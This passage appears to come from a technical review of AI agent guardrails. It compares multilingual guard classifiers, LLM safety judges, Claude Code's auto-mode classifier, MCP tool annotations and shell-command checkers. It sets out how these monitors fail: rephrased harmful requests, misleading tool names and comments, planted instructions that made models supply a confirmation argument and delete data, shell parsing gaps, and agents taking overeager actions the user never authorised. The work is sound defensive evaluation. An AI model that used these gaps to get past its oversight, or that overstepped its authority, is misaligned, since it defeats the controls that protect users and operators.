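|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 88.0 | Not applicable |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 86.1 | Not applicable |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.6* | 78.3* |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 84.3* | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 83.0* | 80.0* |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 0.8 billion | Not applicable | 83.1 |
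| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 62.1* | 53.4 |

Scores with an asterisk come from a slightly different version of the test. Among the guards compared in *PGuard* (2026), PolyGuard-Qwen also scores highest on requests (86.9), but YuFeng-XGuard-8B scores highest on answers (79.3).

The top score for answers is probably too high, because Lenin and colleagues generated corrective training data from the model's failures on this same benchmark. The data contained none of the benchmark's own texts, but the model's F1 rose from 64.9 to 83.1 after training on it.

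Each comparison also comes from a team that built one of the competing guards, and the results don't always agree. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 57 for PolyGuard-Qwen on PolyGuardPrompts answers, 17 points below the figure in the table. A difference of two or three points between guards is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

PolyGuardPrompts also leaves out the languages where guards are likely to be weakest. Its 17 languages include Czech, Swedish and Thai, but no African language and only one from South Asia, Hindi.

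Zhao and colleagues built a test that relies less on translation. They extracted rules from AI regulations and official guidance in 13 language settings and had LLMs write requests directly in each language. They then rewrote the harmful requests as formal enquiries with local detail. Recall fell from 67% to 21% for PolyGuard-Qwen and from 44% to 4% for the largest Qwen3Guard on the rewritten versions. OpenAI's hosted moderation service caught 1% of the plain requests and almost none of the formal ones.

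Language is only one possible reason for these low figures. GPT-OSS-Safeguard received the relevant rule with each request, and its recall fell only from 94% to 72%. Most of the other guards relied on their own definitions of harm, which may not cover everything a local regulation forbids. OpenAI's service scored 62 on requests in PolyGuardPrompts, so it doesn't fail on multilingual text in general.

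### What a list of supported languages means

Vendors often say how many languages a guard supports. Bansal and Mishra list 8 languages for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard, 29 for DuoGuard and 100 for CREST. These counts don't show how well a guard works in each language. Hindi and Thai are among Llama Guard 3's eight languages, but in the *X-Guard* tests its accuracy was 72.8% in Hindi and 75.0% in Thai, compared with 92.4% in English.

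A cloud guardrail service may offer both a word filter and a classifier, and the two may support different languages. Buyers should check which languages each supports and ask for the rates of misses and false blocks in each language they use.

### Languages in which guards miss more

HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. An agent using this guard would therefore protect Hindi speakers less than English speakers, and some models already refuse fewer harmful requests in Hindi. Averages over 17 languages don't show this gap because most of the others are European languages with miss rates close to English.

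Semantic classifiers seem to do even worse in smaller languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two guards with human labels on models' answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard agreed with the labels on all the Korean answers, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma Guard's agreement ranged from 88% in Korean to 64% in Swahili. The human labelers read Korean translations of every answer, so translation errors may explain part of the gap. With 50 prompts per language, each percentage could also easily be off by ten points or more.

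*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, likewise reports the highest scores in English for every family of guard models, and calls English results a "deceptive ceiling".

Guards don't always perform better in English than in other languages with plenty of text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares five guards on harmful prompts in Russian and English. Four of them caught a larger share in Russian. The exception, WildGuard, caught 73.6% in Russian and 90.9% in English. The two sets of prompts may not be equally hard, but the results show that one guard's language gap doesn't reliably predict another's.

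### False blocks caused by language

A guard can also learn to treat a language as a sign of danger. In an early design, HaloGuard's developers translated only the harmful training examples, so almost all of the guard's training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls this the script-to-label shortcut.

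The developers then translated harmless counterparts as well, covering 46 languages, so that every script appeared with both labels. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version, this greatly reduced the problem in some languages but not in others.

| Languages | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
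| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The overall averages are consistent with the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, so the last two rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai. The report's text compares the false-block rates with the 4.3% rate in English, but that figure comes from different test sets.

Script alone can't explain the Hindi and Thai results, because the false-block rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are close to the English one. The developers' explanation, a shortage of harmful training examples, can't fully explain them either. Such examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but even less of the data for Arabic-script languages (27.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%). Translation quality or how well the original model handled each language may also play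 a part.

The Indic group's F1 of 66.2 shows little of what these error rates would mean in practice. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 Hindi requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates in the table, the guard would block about 9 of the harmful requests and 678 of the 990 harmless ones. A team would probably have to turn the guard off for Hindi or raise its threshold, which would let more harmful requests through.

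HaloGuard 2.0, which checks answers, has the opposite problem in Hindi. It blocks only 12.8% of harmless answers but misses 22.2% of harmful ones. The two guards have different tasks, but the comparison shows why a team needs both error rates for each language.

### Mixed-language text

Tool calls, like ordinary sentences, can mix languages, but training data for guards usually contains less of this mixing. Each of HaloGuard 1.0's translated training examples is in a single language, and its developers say the guard only partly covers mixtures such as Hindi and English.

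In a test on harmful requests that mix languages, Bansal and Mishra report F1 scores of 92.5 for the larger version of CREST, 90.6 for PolyGuard-Qwen, 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard. DuoGuard supports more languages than PolyGuard, so broad coverage doesn't guarantee good results on mixed-language requests.

A translate-first system can separate the languages in a prompt before translating them. X-Guard, which does this, classified 83% of 100 mixed-language prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. But X-Guard splits text mainly at sentence boundaries, and a tool call may have only one foreign word among English field names. A language detector could easily label the whole call English, and the foreign word would then not be translated.

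### When the policy is in another language

Some guardrails are general LLMs that receive a written policy with each text. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tests whether the language of the policy affects the verdict. The researchers wrote 30 questions about asylum in English, translated them into Farsi and gave both versions to three LLMs. Three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

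| Guardrail | What counted as a different result | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | A change of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | 36–53% |
| GPT-5-nano | A switch between pass and fail | 10–21% |
| FlowJudge | A change of at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0–3.3% |

The ranges cover answers from the three LLMs. Some changes may be random, since a guardrail can give different verdicts on the same answer. The researchers ran GPT-5-nano three times and averaged the results, but ran Glider and FlowJudge only once.

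FlowJudge may be consistent only because it gives almost everything a high score. A Farsi-speaking researcher gave one model's answers an average of 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. Under the English policy, FlowJudge gave the same answers 4.20 and 4.65, so it rated the Farsi answers higher than the English ones. Only one person scored the answers, but she rated Farsi answers lower than English ones for all three models.

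A company that translates its safety policy for a local office could change what its guard allows, even if the translation is accurate. Using the same policy text in every office would avoid this, though the language of the answers could still affect the guard's verdicts. Mozilla.ai plans further tests in English, Farsi and Spanish, according to *From Evaluation to Guardrails*.

### From requests and answers to tool calls

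None of these error rates apply directly to tool calls. HaloGuard 1.0 doesn't inspect tool calls, and HaloGuard 2.0 covers them only when they appear as text in an answer. The other tests in this section also use requests, answers or similar passages of text.

Most of these guards look for harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons or committing fraud. Deleting a customer record isn't harmful in this sense, so a guard could recognise that `eliminar_cliente` means "delete customer" and still correctly label the call safe under its policy. To block the call, a team would have to supply examples of forbidden operations or write a policy describing them. The studies don't measure how well such a policy works on tool calls in several languages.

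Tool names also give a classifier less context than whole sentences do. A translator that sees only the German name `Entfernung`, which can mean "distance" or "removal", has to guess which is meant. The tool's description and arguments may resolve the ambiguity, but structured data and misleading names can also cause errors.

Even a classifier that understood language perfectly would miss some tools. In the earlier ten-tool example, a classifier given only the tools' names might catch `eliminar_cliente`, `purge_archive` and perhaps `dlt_cust`, as well as the tools that the word list blocked. Catching all three would raise coverage from 29% to 71%, but the classifier would still miss `tx_4471` and `run_query`.

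## Errors that semantic classifiers add

A keyword filter's verdict depends only on its list and the text of the call. A semantic classifier may also read a written policy, a tool's description and the agent's reasons for acting. Differences in any of these can change its verdict even when the action has the same effect.

### Rewording the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave LLM judges records of what agents had done and a policy to apply. They kept each record the same and rewrote the policy, to test three principles:

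- Rewording a policy without changing its meaning shouldn't change the verdict.
- Making it stricter or more lenient should change verdicts in the expected direction.
- Any other instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

Some rewrites changed the wording, for example from "must not" to "is prohibited from". Others rearranged sentences or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites kept the policy's meaning.

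LLM judges can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers ran each prompt three times to measure how often this happened, then subtracted that rate from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between identical runs | Extra changes: words replaced | Extra changes: sentences rearranged | Extra changes: exceptions moved |
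|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | −0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 1.1 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 5.8 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. Replacing words had little effect except on Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions affected three of the four small models by more than six points. In one case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labelled the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy, but safe once the exceptions came first, although none of them applied. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no extra changes, but its verdicts still varied between identical runs.

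Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Cosmetic changes altered only a fraction as many, so Weng and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

They also report that, depending on the model, 18–43% of all changed verdicts involved a clear-cut case and a rewrite that kept the meaning. If changes were equally likely for every case and rewrite, this share would be about 30%, since half of the sampled cases were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. DeepSeek's 43% is well above that, but GPT-5.6-sol's 31% is close to it.

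Adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as a version number, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of classifier verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

### Changing the format of the call

Many agents act by writing code or shell commands instead of structured tool calls. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote 1,938 recorded actions as Python and as shell commands, keeping the user's request, the earlier steps and the effect of each action the same. The table shows results for the 868 harmless actions from one of the paper's two sources.

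| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in the original format | Change in shell format (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised guard models for agents, and the last two are general models acting as judges. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge plans or whole runs, which may explain their poor starting rates. TS-Guard was built for single steps, but it still blocked 29% of harmless actions in shell format, compared with 8% in structured calls, so a team that tested it only on structured calls would underestimate its error rate on shell commands.

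A 40-line parser that turned the commands back into structured calls removed the problem. It worked because the researchers had written every command in one regular style. Scripts that agents write are much harder to convert, for the same reasons that keyword filters are bad at predicting what a shell will run.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found in *TraceSafe* that a guard's performance depends on how well it handles structured data. They took successful agent runs and inserted one of 12 faults into each, such as a leaked password or an invented argument. They then tested 13 general models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 examples. Scores correlated at about 0.8 with accuracy in describing structured data, 0.63 with coding ability and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks.

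Skill with structured data therefore predicted success, but safety training did not, as far as jailbreak tests measure it. This is partly because seven of the 12 faults are errors in tool definitions or arguments, such as a missing data type, which a model that reads structured data well would be expected to find. The result is weaker evidence of whether a guard can recognise a correctly written but harmful deletion.

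When Chen and colleagues asked models only whether a run was safe, general models tended to flag too many runs and guards too few. Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and every faultless one. Llama Guard flagged 19% of the faulty runs and 2.5% of the faultless ones. Models did better when asked to choose among five broad categories. With this method, Qwen3-14B flagged 83% of the faulty runs and 16% of the faultless ones, the best balance in the study.

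A guard can also fail to use information it has. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) used pairs of TraceSafe runs that differed only in the definition of the tool being called. Three guards' verdicts separated the safe run from the unsafe one no better than chance, but a probe of the guards' internal activity ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time.

Two open-source guardrails also did badly at checking whether an agent's function calls were valid. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested Glider and FlowJudge on 13,054 calls. A valid call had to use an existing tool, suit the request and have enough parameters. Glider's F1 score was 0.38. FlowJudge's was 0.09 without examples and 0.5 with three examples in its prompt.

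FlowJudge was also inconsistent, with agreement between repeated runs of about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the same correct request for a traffic record three times, it twice marked the call as faulty. In one of those two runs, it confirmed that all the necessary parameters were present, then marked the call down for missing details. Neither model was designed for this task, so the results are a reason for caution about using general-purpose guardrails on tool calls, but they don't show what a purpose-built one could do.

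### Names, labels and explanations

Classifiers use names as evidence, which helps them recognise `eliminar_cliente` but can mislead them when a name is wrong. Most research on this concerns program code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions without changing what the code did. Models generally did worse with uninformative names, and misleading names often shifted their answers towards the wrong meaning. Prompts and fine-tuning didn't remove the effect. The models tested were old, and GPT-4o-mini was among the larger ones.

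Other studies give an idea of its size:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *NameTrap* (2026) | Variable names in code that six coding agents worked on | Insecure code in 31.1% of cases with misleading names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones |
| *Aletheia* (2026) | Names in correct code that models compared with incorrect code | 56% of changed answers switched to the incorrect code, against 50% for random switching |
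| *Aletheia* | Comments that wrongly reported an error in the correct code | 71% of changed answers switched to the incorrect code |

*NameTrap* measures what agents write, so its figures aren't error rates for guards. In *Aletheia*, comments had a much larger effect than names.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), by Shahriar and colleagues, also reports that notes such as "marked SAFE" shifted the verdicts of all eight models on unchanged code. The notes mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on how well they told safe code from unsafe code. But Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though that test used 100 samples and could easily have missed a small effect.

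Stronger models may be less easily misled by names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led both people and models to confident wrong answers, but that models trained to reason were more robust. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a small case study of Claude Opus 4.6, the model identified reversed meanings in readable code but kept the wrong names when the code had been deliberately scrambled.

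Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. One fault in TraceSafe is a description that contradicts the tool's name, such as a `delete_user` tool described as adding a user. When models had to identify the exact fault, Qwen3-14B recognised this fault in 5% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 91%. But Gemini also reported faults in more than half of the faultless runs.

Designers can leave some misleading text out of the classifier's input. The prompt for the LLM judge in *AgentTrust* (2026) includes the tool's name and a description. Anthropic removes descriptions, the agent's messages and tool results from the input to Claude Code's classifier, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad call. Including messages and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

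However, removing explanations doesn't help every guard. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger left out the agent's stated reasoning, the rate of wrongly blocked actions fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 but rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG. Names are even harder to remove, because they are often the best evidence of what a call does. Shen and colleagues' models lost accuracy when neutral placeholders replaced informative names.

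### Claude Code's auto mode

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure that later reached 97%. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, which it places behind fixed rules:

1. The user's permission rules apply first, except for allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Built-in tools that only read or search can also run at once.
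2. File edits inside the project folder run without review, because users can inspect them later through version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and calls to external tools.

The classifier has a fast stage that answers yes or no and is tuned to block when in doubt. Only the calls it flags go to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

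| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history. A word list can't make this mistake because it doesn't check for consent, which is also why it blocks deletions that the user has explicitly requested.

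*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation, found much higher error rates on harder cases. It used 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose permitted scope was not. In working on these requests, agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that the second rule allowed without review. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

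Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to their own deliberately ambiguous tasks. The 81.0% is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, but it shows that unclear requests are a serious weakness.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection.

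### Cost, delay and repeatability

In *POLAR* (2026), a gate based on fixed rules added no model calls, while an LLM critic normally added two for each action that would change something. General LLMs also add much more delay than guard models, as the tests on simulated robots showed. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes guards that rely on long reasoning as impractical for checking every tool call.

Auto mode's two stages limit this overhead, because only about one harmless call in 12 needs the slower stage. Fewer prompts also save users time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

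Classifiers are harder to audit than fixed rules. An LLM judge may give a different verdict when run again on the same input, and FlowJudge's explanations show that a judge's stated reason may not support its verdict. A vendor can also update the model, which may change verdicts even if nobody has edited the policy. Auditors therefore need to record the model version and the exact prompt with each decision.

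### False blocks when harmful actions are rare

Even a low false-block rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions stops about 50 of them (0.005 × 9,990). If it misses 17% of the harmful ones, it stops about eight. The share of its blocks that are correct is

h × (1 − m) / (h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × b)

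where h is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the miss rate and b is the false-block rate. Here the result is 14%. The table applies the same assumption of 10 harmful actions to other published error rates.

| Classifier | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| Auto mode, fast stage alone | 9 | 849 | 1% |
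| TS-Guard, structured calls | 9 | 779 | 1% |
| TS-Guard, shell commands | 9 | about 2,900 | 0.3% |

These rates come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the products. They do show why Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks, since people would be unlikely to keep using a system that wrongly stopped 849 actions a day to catch one more harmful one.

At a false-block rate of 0.5%, a session of 200 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent. In auto mode, the agent usually only has to retry after a block, because it receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In the first example, 50 of the 58 blocked actions are harmless, so a person who had to review them all could soon fall into the habit of approving them.

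### When rules and classifiers work better together

A team can run both a rule and a classifier and block a call if either one flags it. This helps only to the extent that the two miss different calls, which is also true of combining a model's refusals with a filter.

Suppose the rules miss 40% of harmful calls and the classifier misses 17%. If the classifier also misses 17% of the harmful calls that the rules miss, 6.8% of harmful calls get through both. The share could be as low as zero, if the rules catch everything the classifier misses, or as high as 17%, if they catch none of it and so add no protection beyond the classifier's.

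No published study seems to measure this overlap for keyword filters and classifiers on tool calls. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides enough data to calculate it for people and a classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, so adding a person raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier allowed probably looked acceptable to people too.

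The most useful rules to add to a classifier contain information it lacks. A rule for `delete_customer` adds little protection if the classifier already recognises the name, whereas a rule for `tx_4471` supplies a meaning the classifier couldn't have guessed. *TRACE* (2026) describes a classifier that missed a dangerous increase in an assembly line's speed because nothing in the run looked like an attack. A fixed upper limit on the speed argument would have blocked the increase.

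Rules can also prevent errors about consent. Auto mode now has "hard deny" rules, which organisations can extend, for actions that it should never approve even if the user asks. For these actions, the classifier doesn't have to decide whether a vague request counts as permission.

If a rule wrongly allows a call before it reaches the classifier, the classifier can't catch the mistake. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, such mistakes helped raise the miss rate from 70.3% for the classifier to 81.0% for the whole system.

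Adding block rules increases false blocks unless the rules and the classifier wrongly block the same calls. If each wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless calls, together they could block up to 100 harmless calls a day in the earlier example. A rule that catches only harmful calls that the classifier would also catch can still save time and give repeatable results, but any harmless calls that it alone blocks add to the false blocks without improving protection.

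## Rules based on effects, and tests for the remaining gaps

Keyword filters and semantic classifiers both infer an action's effect mainly from text. A rule can avoid most naming problems by relying instead on an effect that the developer has declared, an exact specification of permitted commands, or limits that the operating system or an account enforces. `delete_customer`, `eliminar_cliente` and `tx_4471` then get the same treatment if they do the same thing. These rules lead to extra prompts, blocked work or maintenance, and they can't detect when a permitted action is inappropriate.

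### Effects that developers declare

An MCP developer can attach annotations to a tool's definition, much as AWS assigns access levels to its actions:

```json
{
  "name": "eliminar_cliente",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true
  }
}
```

`readOnlyHint` is true if the tool changes nothing. `destructiveHint` is true if the tool can destroy something instead of only adding to it, so it matters only for tools that aren't read-only. Two other hints indicate whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. A filter that uses these fields doesn't need to recognise the Spanish word for "delete".

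If a developer leaves out both hints, the host (the program that runs the model and forwards its calls) should by default assume that the tool can destroy data. At worst, a missing annotation should cause an unnecessary confirmation prompt. A false `readOnlyHint: true` is more dangerous because the host may then skip the prompt.

The Model Context Protocol specification tells hosts to distrust tool annotations unless they come from a trusted server. A March post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) points out that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and recommends network controls or sandboxes for anyone who needs a guarantee. It also warns that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. An agent that can search private email, read web pages and send messages could leak data, even if each tool's annotations are correct.

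Many developers don't annotate their tools at all. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* found no annotation on 26.0% of 98,291 tools in a July 2026 snapshot of MCP's official registry. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and annotated all of them. Without that publisher, 47.2% have no annotation. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found a share of 58.8% in a random sample of servers. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found no annotation on 82.5% of the tools in 100 servers from GitHub, a sample that favoured popular servers.

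The share varies so much between samples that a team should count its own tools. This may not take long, because every server in Afsar's sample had annotations on either all of its tools or none.

None of these counts shows whether the annotations are true. The closest evidence comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, which used an LLM-based checker to compare tools' descriptions with their code. The checker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had both (11.2%). About a quarter of the flagged cases involved undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions. In another case, a tool was described as requiring the user's approval for each order on a financial exchange, but its code submitted orders without it.

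The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the checker's accuracy on a test set of 400 tools implies that it wrongly flags about 4% of consistent ones. If it does the same on the larger collection, about a third of the flags are wrong and the true rate is close to 8%. That is still high enough that a team should check what a tool does before relying on its developer's description.

### Whether anyone asks before a destructive call

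A declared effect helps only if a program acts on it. The server can send a question through the host asking the user to confirm a call, or the host can ask the user itself. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of both servers and hosts to find out what happens by default. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

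For the servers, they sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and sorted the destructive tools into five tiers.

| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and it doesn't declare the tool destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Declares the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
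| T3 | Asks the user if the host can pass on the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82–95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43–88% for T0 alone.

T2 offers little protection against planted instructions. In one test, a list of notes contained an instruction to delete an extra note. The instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, but the models supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts, and the deletion went through.

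Hosts rarely fill the gap. Of 41 open-source hosts, seven prompt before ordinary MCP calls, one uses the annotations to decide whether to prompt, one uses an LLM classifier, and 32 have no approval step by default. All 16 agent-building toolkits are among these 32, although 12 of them let developers add a check. In 39 of the 41 hosts, declaring a tool destructive did not affect whether the host prompted the user.

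Yao and colleagues then paired the destructive tools with the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, a destructive call could run without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered this to 47.5%. These are percentages of tool-host pairs, so they don't show how often real users are exposed.

If every host prompted unless a tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the 60.7% would fall to 5.4%. The figure doesn't reach zero because some destructive tools have false annotations. Including tools that the researchers' software missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all hosts.

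A rule based on effects would also trigger many unnecessary prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share that triggers a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often as prompts accumulated, so some of the extra protection would probably be lost in practice. A team can avoid many of these prompts by correctly annotating its own read-only tools.

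### How well names identified destructive tools

Yao and colleagues used software to find tools that might be destructive. It flagged tools whose names contained verbs such as "delete", "send" and "execute", unless the name started with a reading verb such as "get". It also flagged tools that had a destructive annotation, a description that mentioned permanent effects, or code for confirming actions.

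They listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to see what the software had overlooked. Of the 1,519 tools, 319 were destructive, and the software had flagged 54 of those (17%). It had failed to find 131 of the destructive tools in the source code, for reasons unrelated to their names. It had flagged 29% of the 188 it did find.

This is one of the few measurements of how well a list of English verbs recognises dangerous tools in real software. Detection also used the tools' annotations and descriptions, so matching names alone would have done no better. But the missed tools came from only 17 repositories, and "destructive" here includes sending messages, which many guardrails allow. A company's list could do much better or worse on its own tools.

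The audit also suggests that developers fail to declare many destructive tools. In the 40 repositories, 21% of tools were destructive, but only 3.1% of the tools in the census declared a destructive operation. The two figures come from different samples and use different definitions, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Specifying what a command may do

Annotations help little with a shell tool, because its effect depends on the command. Even with an allowlist of harmless programs, which seems safer, the filter must still interpret the command, and the shell may then interpret it differently.

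*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured how often the checkers in eight coding agents approved commands whose effects broke the policy. Li gave each command to the vendor's own checker and separately ran it in an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed.

The checkers failed in three ways. Some divided a command differently from the shell and so overlooked part of it. All eight approved commands in which a program permitted as read-only wrote a file or started another program, and each did so in 9 to 47 of the 55 test cases. In one product, matching an allow rule also turned off the sandbox that would have contained the damage. When two frontier models drove the eight agents, forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of model and agent, although two involved an agent that allows shell commands by default.

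Li's remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation:

1. It converts the command once into a typed plan, which records each program, its arguments, and where its input and output go. If the command uses a shell feature that ShellPlan doesn't support, it stops and asks for approval.
2. It checks each program against a positive specification, which lists the options and the number of arguments that the program may have. Anything else needs approval.
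3. It fills in variables and wildcards, then checks the actual values.
4. It starts each program directly from the plan, without giving the text to a shell.

For example, `sort names.txt | head -n 5` shows the first five names in alphabetical order. ShellPlan's plan contains the following information.

| Program | Options | File | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | None | `names.txt` | To `head` |
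| `head` | `-n 5` | None | To the agent |

The specifications are essential, since an earlier prototype without them approved 32 of the 55 cases in which ordinary programs had forbidden effects. They also remove the need to list synonyms, because ShellPlan doesn't approve a program simply for not being forbidden. A team that wants its agent to read files can specify a few programs for the purpose and ignore the other 200 or so.

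ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases under read-only policies. Li also compared it with other gates on tasks that ten models carried out. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that needed approval failed.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 seconds |
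| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 milliseconds |

ShellPlan may hinder ordinary work less than the drop from 93 to 74 completed tasks suggests, because 40 of the 100 tasks deliberately asked for shell features it doesn't support. On the other 60, completions fell from 53 to 49. Stronger models also did better, usually by rewriting the command. With ShellPlan, the six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, while the four smaller models completed 18 of their 40, down from 33 without a gate.

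An agent's habits can greatly increase the share of read-only steps that are held back. ShellPlan admitted 75% of the read-only steps in recorded runs from one collection but none of the 108 in another, where every command began by changing the working folder. Those folder changes and one missing program accounted for 90% of the read-only steps ShellPlan held back, so a little more development could let it admit most of them.

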